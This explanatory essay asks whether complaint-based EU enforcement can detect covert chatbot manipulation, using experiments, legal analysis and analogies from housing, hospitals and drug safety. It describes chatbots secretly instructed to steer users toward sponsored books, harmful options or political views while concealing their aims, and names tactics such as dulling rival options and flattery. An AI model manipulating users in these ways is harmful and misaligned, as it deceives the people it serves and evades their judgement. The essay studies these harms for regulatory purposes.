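# Can complaint-driven enforcement catch AI harms that victims never notice?

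## What has to happen before anyone complains about a chatbot?

Under complaint-driven enforcement, an authority mostly acts after someone reports a suspected violation. An authority can also open an investigation without a complaint, which is called an own-initiative inquiry. The European Union's laws on personal data and on artificial intelligence (AI) allow both, and they give the public a right to complain. That right helps people who know what happened to them. But a chatbot can influence what people believe, feel or buy without their realising it, and those people have no reason to complain.

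Suppose a reader asks a shopping chatbot for a novel, and the shop has instructed it to promote certain titles. She cannot see the instruction. The chatbot asks about her tastes and warmly describes one of the promoted books. She picks it, enjoys the exchange and thinks no more about it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a similar situation with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the titles at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored title, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page that moved sponsored titles towards the top. Chatbot users were also more satisfied with the experience than people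 who searched, and fewer than one in four of those whom the chatbot steered without warning reported any bias.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or distorting a person's judgement, often to serve an aim hidden from them. The bookshop case is an example of covert steering, in which the chatbot pushes the user towards a goal that nobody has told them about.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

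The first obstacles to a complaint are in the injured person's own mind. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe three steps that turn an injury into a dispute. "Naming" is recognising that an experience was harmful. "Blaming" is holding a person or organisation responsible and believing that something might be done. "Claiming" is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. They call an injury that has not yet been named an unperceived injurious experience. An example is cancer in someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test site and does not yet know that she is ill.

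One of their examples shows that naming has two parts, noticing a symptom and seeing it as a wrong. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation knew they had trouble breathing after ten years, but they took it for granted as part of the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they stopped taking this for granted. The reader with her novel is at an earlier stage than the workers were, since she has no symptom to reinterpret.

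Felstiner and colleagues also observed that a failure to perceive an injury may be "externally manipulated". They had in mind the people responsible for the radiation, who might control what the neighbours learn. In that example the concealment is a separate act from the harm, whereas hiding the aim is part of how covert steering works.

Blaming can also fail, because people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or voice a grievance. A reader who finds her novel dull will probably blame her own choice. Even people who know exactly what happened may not feel wronged. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, then asked them again whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar. In the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who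 had first chosen to keep it did so again. However, a person can keep a book and still resent how it was sold to her.

### The chain as a product

With the regulator's part added, the road from a hidden harm to a sanction has seven steps:

1. The person notices the influence.
2. She sees it as a wrong.
3. She blames the company that provides the chatbot.
4. She complains to an authority.
5. The complaint passes the admissibility check, in which the authority decides whether it contains what the law requires.
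6. The authority investigates.
7. The authority finds an infringement and imposes a sanction.

Let p₁ be the probability of the first step, p₂ the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. The probability that one person's experience leads to a sanction through her own complaint is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇.

No factor can be larger than 1, so P can never be larger than p₁, and if p₁ is zero, P is zero however well the later steps work. Suppose, for illustration, that one affected person in a hundred notices and that half of the remaining cases survive each of the six later steps. Then P is 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 in 10,000. A simpler form might raise p₄, and more investigators might raise p₆. But even if reforms made all six later steps certain, P would rise only to 1 in 100, because the other ninety-nine people would never enter the procedure.

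Felstiner and colleagues made a similar point about courts. They wrote that most of the attrition happens in the early stages, while governments had focused on the late ones through small claims courts, waived fees and legal aid. They suspected that such reforms would mainly help people who had already turned their experience into a dispute. Surveys of the public don't capture all of this early attrition either. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, which discusses survey research on disputes, concedes that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded".

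But a regulator does not need to hear from every victim. On the same invented figures, the chance that an affected person complains is 0.01 × 0.5³, or 1 in 800. If a chatbot steers 10,000 people and they act independently, the regulator can expect about twelve complaints and is almost certain to receive at least one. Complaints can therefore give warning of a harm that a few people notice, even when nearly everyone stays silent.

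The reply holds only if p₁ is above zero, because a technique that nobody notices produces no complaints, however many people use the product. Even when some people do complain, twelve complaints could come from 10,000 affected people or from 500, depending on the noticing rate, which is the share of affected people who realise that they were influenced. That rate can't be worked out from complaints alone.

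Publicity can remove some of the barriers to complaining. Felstiner and colleagues recount that a woman went on Chicago television to describe her successful claim against police who had strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. They already knew what the police had done to them, and the broadcast helped with the steps after noticing by giving them a reason to be angry instead of ashamed. Users who read a news story about a chatbot steering people could learn that they might have been affected, but the story could not give them a memory of it happening.

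### Fire alarms and police patrols

Relying on complaints is often a deliberate and sensible choice. The best-known argument for it comes from American political science, in McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which describes two ways Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules and procedures that let outsiders raise the matter when an agency goes wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which critics had accused of neglecting oversight, was rationally choosing fire alarms over police patrols.

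One reason for that choice is that patrols spend time on conduct that turns out to be in order, whereas alarms leave much of the detection to the people affected. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes patrols as mundane, routine monitoring and cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's view that members of Congress gain little at elections from the time and effort. Alarms also direct attention to what people care about. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an unsigned set of study notes, adds that legislators often state their goals vaguely, which makes a violation hard to recognise until a third party complains, and that the complaint then shows which person or group the agency has offended.

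All of this assumes that somebody pulls the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008), restating the theory in a study of why legislators intervene in agency decisions, write that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. That is plausible for a trade association that follows an agency's every ruling. It is less plausible for a chatbot user, who sees only her own conversation and has nothing to compare it with. A regulator also lacks some of Congress's reasons for waiting for complaints. A politician who wants votes loses little by ignoring a harm that no voter has noticed, but a regulator still has a duty to enforce a ban when the victims are content.

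### What EU law asks of a complainant

Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives a person the right to complain to a data protection authority if she "considers" that the processing of her personal data infringes the regulation. *Chapter VIII*, on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), reproduces this wording. The authority must then investigate to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant about progress and the result, according to *Complaint about data breaches lodged with supervisory authorities* from Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI).

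In 2025 the European Parliament and Council adopted a regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, the GDPR. It calls complaints "an essential source of information for detecting infringements". From 2 April 2027, the date given by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), it will set a single list of what complaints about cross-border processing must contain. An individual must give her name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged infringement. Authorities may not require more information before admitting the complaint, although national formalities such as language and signature still apply. She does not normally have to contact the company first, but her report counts as a complaint only if it concerns her own data.

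Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative AI practices. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines for breaching Article 5 run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

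The two thresholds of distortion and harm exclude many practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the European Commission's guidelines, distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The provider need not have intended this. Harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on its severity, scale, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and on the vulnerability of those affected. The guidelines also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Boine's (2025) doctoral thesis on EU law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that the ban rests on mistaken ideas about human rationality and leaves out a wide range of manipulative practices.

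Buying one unwanted novel would hardly amount to significant harm. Thousands of such small losses might, because scale and cumulative effects count, but a single buyer can't see the other buyers' losses.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation "having grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so this right is wider than the one in the GDPR. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work.

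Complaints about AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises go to that office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against certain providers. It has an online complaints tool, whose page was last updated on 31 July 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, leave contact details, name the country where the incident occurred, and describe the alleged infringement in detail. Anonymous reports go through a separate tool for people who work with AI companies. The complaints tool does not accept complaints about other EU laws, including the consumer law that might fit the bookshop case better.

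The contented reader could complete some of this, but not the parts that matter most:

| What the law or the form asks for | Could a buyer who noticed nothing supply it? |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details | Yes |
| Country where the incident occurred | Yes, if she knew there had been an incident |
| The company concerned | She could name the shop, though perhaps not the maker of the underlying model |
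| A belief, or grounds to consider, that someone broke the law | No |
| A detailed description of the infringement | No; she could describe a pleasant conversation about novels |

A buyer who does become suspicious still has trouble telling whether the chatbot's persuasion caused her purchase. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot was persuasive. So of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, about 27 would probably have chosen one anyway, and none of the 61 could have known whether they were among those 27. The researchers could estimate the effect of persuasion because they randomly assigned people to the two chatbots, but a complainant can observe only her own purchase.

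## Do people notice when a chatbot steers them?

Regulators can't work out from complaints what share of steered users notice, but experimenters can measure it because they choose which participants the chatbot steers and can question them afterwards. The measured share depends a good deal on the method. It is probably higher than in everyday use when researchers ask directly about bias, because the question alerts participants that there may have been some. It is lower when researchers wait for participants to raise the matter themselves.

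### Asking book buyers about bias

In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues compared five versions of the shop. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The researchers defined "detection accuracy" as the share of named books that were sponsored, and scored anyone who had perceived no bias as zero.

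| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

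When the chatbot was instructed only to persuade, 22.3% of participants perceived bias, compared with 14.6% when it was also instructed to hide its persuasion. Those who perceived bias were mostly right about which books the chatbot was promoting, so the low scores come mainly from people who perceived no bias.

Some participants would have been suspicious even of a chatbot that was not trying to persuade them. In the version with neutral descriptions, overall accuracy was 3.6%, and accuracy among participants who perceived bias was 37.6%, which implies that about 10% of participants perceived bias (3.6 / 37.6). Hidden persuasion therefore raised the share of suspicious participants by only about five percentage points.

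The transcripts suggest one reason so few people noticed. Salvi and colleagues coded them for eleven persuasive strategies, and the two that best predicted the choice of a sponsored book both played down the other books, one by attaching caveats and warnings and the other by describing them briefly and flatly. A customer who reads a dull description of a book she doesn't know has little reason to suspect the chatbot made it dull on purpose. The link between strategy and choice is only a correlation, though, because the researchers let the models pick their own strategies.

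Before participants learned which books were sponsored, only about 35% had chosen to keep their book instead of taking the dollar. That share later fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their mind. In the search group, where participants also learned that some books were sponsored, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

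The stakes in this experiment were low because participants chose just one e-book, at no cost to themselves. People buying a laptop or a pension might be more suspicious. The experiment also covered only one session, and repeated use could make customers warier or more trusting.

### Waiting for people to mention it

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some decisions were financial, such as picking a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. The others were emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The researchers did not ask them whether the chatbot had ulterior motives.

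One group used a neutral chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The second group's chatbot had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular harmful option. The third group's had the same kind of goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. In the financial tasks, people with either manipulative chatbot switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases. Sabour and colleagues give the rate for the neutral chatbot as 28.3% in their results and 35.8% in their abstract, but the gap is large with either figure. In the emotional tasks, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative chatbots and 12.8% for the neutral one.

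Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful:

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it helpful, financial tasks | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found it helpful, emotional tasks | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of hidden motives, financial tasks | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of hidden motives, emotional tasks | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

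Unprompted remarks are closer to complaints than answers to a direct question are, but counting them misses people who noticed something and didn't write it down. Each group had only about forty people, so 13.2% is about five of them. In the emotional tasks, the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance.

Still, emotional manipulation is plausibly harder to spot than financial manipulation. If a chatbot recommends a fitness tracker, the buyer can check the advice against the tracker's price and reviews. There is no similar way to check advice to avoid a friend after an argument, and the person may never learn what would have happened otherwise. If the difference is real, a regulator that relies on complaints will hear too little about emotional manipulation relative to the financial kind.

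### Conversations that users liked

Researchers set up the situations in both experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Language models did the reading, to protect users' privacy. A smaller model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales of what the researchers call disempowerment potential:

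- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

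When Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with those of human raters, over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and the researchers warn against treating the results as precise.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

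These rates cover conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not they did. The researchers could not see what users did afterwards or what they really valued, so they looked separately for signs in the text that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and actual value judgement distortion in none. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

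Most of these conversations were not covert steering either. Anthropic stresses that users asked Claude what to do or write, and Claude complied. Nobody had given it a hidden goal. The study therefore can't measure how often people notice covert steering, but it shows how they rate conversations that may be bad for them.

For that part, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Rating is optional, so the sample probably overrepresents conversations that went very well or very badly.

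Users' approval fell below average when conversations contained signs that they had acted or made value judgements against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, immediately regretted it and told Claude they should have trusted their own intuition. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it. Most of these users kept believing it, even though the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble.

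A regulator might therefore hear from the person whose message ended a relationship, because she has seen the result and can connect it to the chatbot's advice. It is much less likely to hear from someone who now believes a conspiracy theory and is grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

### Eight weeks of hidden political persuasion

The best evidence that covert steering may be weak comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

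For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

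The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely views differ across people. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a yes-or-no vote, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

The hidden persuasion often didn't reach people. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects to everyday subjects like jobs and money, and partway through they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Those who did were not much affected. A typical conversation in which it came up had 54 words in the sentences naming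 basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Participants noticed the hidden persuasion slightly. At the end of the eight weeks, Velez and colleagues asked them how much they agreed that the chatbot "was trying to persuade me" and "felt biased". On a five-point scale, the hidden persuasion group averaged 0.13 points higher on the first question and 0.12 points higher on the second than people with the unmodified chatbot. Open persuasion was far more obvious, with differences more than ten times as large on both questions.

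An average like this does not show how many people noticed the steering. A rise of 0.13 points could mean that one person in fifteen moved up by two points, or that many people became very slightly uneasy. The participants also had more reason than most users to be alert, because the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information.

The people the chatbot secretly tried to persuade were also a little less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. They did not measurably reduce their use during the experiment, and they trusted the chatbot about as much as the other participants did. Switching to another chatbot is much less work than making a complaint. If they did switch later, the company might see the loss in its figures, but a regulator would learn nothing from it.

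Velez and colleagues think some features of their design made persuasion easier than it would normally be. They paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few people have firm views. Other features may have made persuasion harder. They deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they did not train the model to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do.

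### Does hiding influence weaken it?

Both Salvi and colleagues and Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion had less effect. In the bookshop, the chatbot told to hide its persuasion tailored its pitch to the customer less often and largely stopped giving noticeably flat descriptions of books that weren't sponsored. These strategies were among those that best predicted whether a customer would choose a sponsored book.

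The bookshop figures give a rough estimate of the trade-off between promoting sponsored books and being noticed. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion without an instruction to hide it raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share perceiving bias by about 13. Adding the instruction cut these increases to about 14 and 5 points, a drop of roughly 60% in each. With or without it, a little more than one additional person perceived bias for every three additional people who chose a sponsored book.

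This is somewhat encouraging for complaint-driven enforcement. If strong influence leaves more people suspicious than weak influence does, the worst cases should produce the most complaints. Velez and colleagues similarly write that a company wanting larger effects would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that both would be easier to detect.

But weaker influence can still be substantial. The bookshop chatbot that hid its persuasion produced about 14 extra sponsored choices per 100 customers, and about 85 of every 100 customers noticed no bias even when asked.

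The effect also depends on how often the subject comes up. Customers in a bookshop ask about books, so every conversation is a chance to steer them. Politics comes up much less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. The instruction was secret in the main experiment too, but in the pilot people actually had the conversation. Their views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people whose chatbot gave both sides, about five times the effect of the eight weeks on basic income. The effect was still 0.10 three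 weeks later, but by the end of the main experiment it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Small effects can matter too, because one change to a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, can reach every user. If ten million voters used such a chatbot and it moved 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote. The 1% estimate from Velez and colleagues is uncertain. Their range includes zero, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue, but they accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Complaints are particularly unsuited to catching this kind of harm because the average participant moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a change nobody could notice in their own opinions.

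The chatbots in these experiments hid their influence by arguing less. A persuader can also argue forcefully and hide only who is arguing, or why.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts they used appeared to belong to ordinary members. Some comments were written as if from personal experience, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also had a language model guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

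In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They also wrote that forum users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. They later decided not to publish, so these figures come only from the draft.

The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, after they had collected their data. The moderators told the members in late April, and many reacted angrily. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The complaint came only after the researchers had disclosed the experiment, which a company doing the same thing for profit would have no reason to do.

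### Would labels and warnings lead to more complaints?

If people rarely notice on their own that a chatbot is steering them, the law could require someone to tell them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this kind of disclosure makes a difference (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

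In one experiment, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy and had instructions not to reveal its goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

The AI label had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it, and people did not find the labelled chatbot more manipulative. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, including at least 98% of those who had seen no label.

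Showing people the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, they had named the problem and blamed somebody for it. But average anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. Filing a real complaint takes more effort than agreeing in a survey that a campaign deserves a penalty, and people who aren't angry may not make that effort.

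The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop did less, although they came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection accuracy roughly doubled, but only to 35.1%, even though the labels marked exactly which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label on the book but didn't connect it to how the chatbot was talking. Unlike these labels, which describe the product, the disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested describes what the chatbot is trying to do.

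A warning could also come from separate software that watches the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot whose script included ten manipulative messages. One message described the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels more warmly.

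Participants could click a small flag icon on any message they thought was manipulative. This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring complaints, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Flattery was especially likely to go unnoticed. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in 77% of them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested four types of warning. The one that worked was a dismissible pop-up that appeared at the moment of manipulation. It reduced the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet people in this group flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, hardly more than the 3.7% in the group without any warning. Perhaps they saw no point in reporting something they had already been warned about. Each group had only thirty people, so the experiment could have missed a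 modest increase in flagging. Even so, a tool like this could protect users without giving a regulator any more complaints.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger effect from more detailed warnings. Its 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw an added display that marked manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained which hidden aim they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal, and they judged its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

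The display could mark each tactic because the chatbot planned it before writing its reply, and the researchers had access to the plan, which ordinary users would not. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. The dog in the earlier experiment also worked from text alone and matched the script on about 80% of messages, but its chatbot had instructions to be fairly blatant. Subtler manipulation, which people are least likely to notice, may also be the hardest for a warning tool to find.

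If companies were required to disclose what their chatbots are trying to do, the disclosures would still depend on what each company chose to report, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. They conclude that disclosure should be binding and open to audit. Without checks, customers of a company that ignored the rule would be as unaware as before, and any extra complaints would mostly be about companies that had followed it.

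## How much do complaints miss in other fields?

The chatbot experiments measured how many people notice that something is wrong, but not how many of them would complain to an authority. Research in housing, health care and employment can help fill that gap, because researchers there have counted the same kind of harm twice, once through complaints or voluntary reports and once by a method that does not depend on anyone reporting it.

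### Housing discrimination

A person looking for a flat sees only how the landlord treats her, so if he mentions two vacancies to her and three to the next caller, she has no way of knowing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) uses paired testing to detect such differences. Two equally qualified people, one white and one from a minority, pose as homeseekers and approach the same landlord, and researchers compare what he tells and shows them. HUD released four national studies using this method between 1977 and 2012.

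The latest of the four was HUD's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*. NLIHC, a US group that campaigns for affordable housing, reproduces its results on how many available flats landlords mentioned to each tester:

| Minority tester | White tester heard about more flats | Equal treatment | Minority tester heard about more flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.5% | 54% | 18.5% |
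| Hispanic | 29.1% | 54.7% | 16.2% |
| Asian | 27% | 54.9% | 18.1% |

Some of these differences are accidental, for example when somebody rented a flat between the two visits. Accidents should favour each tester about equally often, so subtracting the last column from the first gives a cautious estimate that ethnicity mattered in 9 to 13 of every 100 visits. The figure for ordinary renters may be higher. According to HUD, the researchers thought their results could understate discrimination, partly because in most markets the minority testers were better qualified than real minority homeseekers.

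Complaints give a very different picture. The National Fair Housing Alliance counted 32,321 housing discrimination complaints nationwide in 2024, one of the highest totals in more than two decades (*New Fair Housing Trends Report Finds Pervasive Discrimination*, 2025). Race, national origin and sex together accounted for 28% of them (JD Supra, *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report*), or about 9,000.

The two counts don't give an exact ratio, because the tests measured a rate per visit and took place twelve years earlier. But at a rate of 9 in 100, just 100,000 visits by Black renters would produce 9,000 cases of worse treatment. The United States has millions of Black renters, and many approach several landlords when they move. Complaints almost certainly capture only a small fraction of the kind of treatment the testers found.

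HUD, the national regulator, handled only 4.85% of the 2024 complaints, or roughly 1,600, while private non-profit organisations handled 74%, according to the alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report*. More than half of the complaints concerned disability. This may be because disability discrimination is easier to notice, since a tenant who asks for a ramp and is refused knows what has happened. It may also be more common, and the complaint figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

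Of the fields covered here, housing is the most like covert steering, because the victim usually has nothing to compare her treatment with. Bankrate (2026) describes a woman in New York who suspected racial discrimination only after flats she had failed to get appeared in the listings again five or six times. A chatbot user has no public listings to make her suspicious. She also lacks the rejected renter's other clue, that she did not get what she wanted.

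Discrimination has also become harder to see. HUD published the 2012 results in *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination* (2013), reporting that blatant discrimination was declining while subtler forms persisted. An agent who politely mentions fewer flats doesn't give a family the grounds for complaint that an open refusal would. If complaints fall, a regulator can't tell whether landlords are treating people more fairly or hiding unfair treatment better.

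### Injuries in hospitals

Hospitals ask their staff to report patient injuries caused by medical care. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examines how many of these injuries staff report, using the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals. Reviewers searched the records for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they checked whether care had injured the patient, and a doctor had to approve their conclusion.

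This review found 354 injuries, and an automated scan of hospital discharge codes found 35. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems caught 4, about 1% of the combined total of 393. Voluntary reports also missed all 22 injuries in the two most severe categories, including eight deaths. However, the three counts add up to the total with no overlap, so the reports may have caught a few injuries that the reviewers missed.

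All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the record review method, and the institute helped pay for the study. They also used a broad definition of injury that included unpreventable harm. But they deliberately picked hospitals with strong safety programmes, where reporting was probably better than average. A later study by Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl (2014), *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, used the same method at one hospital over four years and found that staff had reported 6% of the injuries.

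Newer figures from the United States are better, though still poor. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) compared injuries among patients on Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, with the hospitals' own records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that reporting systems captured 14% of the injuries. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals had missed about half. Part of the improvement may be because the newer report also counted as captured any injuries that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of surveillance.

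The reasons for the missing reports matter more for chatbots than the exact percentages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. Even with training and access to the patient's notes, they did not get as far as "naming" the harm.

Even when a hospital recorded an injury, it often did not tell an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 recorded injuries to the federal government or a state, and that hospitals reported 5. A regulator that relied on AI companies to pass on users' complaints could have the same problem.

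### Side effects of medicines

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can report suspected side effects to a national authority. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

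Serious side effects were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for the more serious ones. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Low reporting isn't inevitable, though. The same review cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

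Most of these studies are old, and reports alone can't show how many cases go unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* lists the unknown extent of under-reporting among its main limitations, because Germany has no current estimate.

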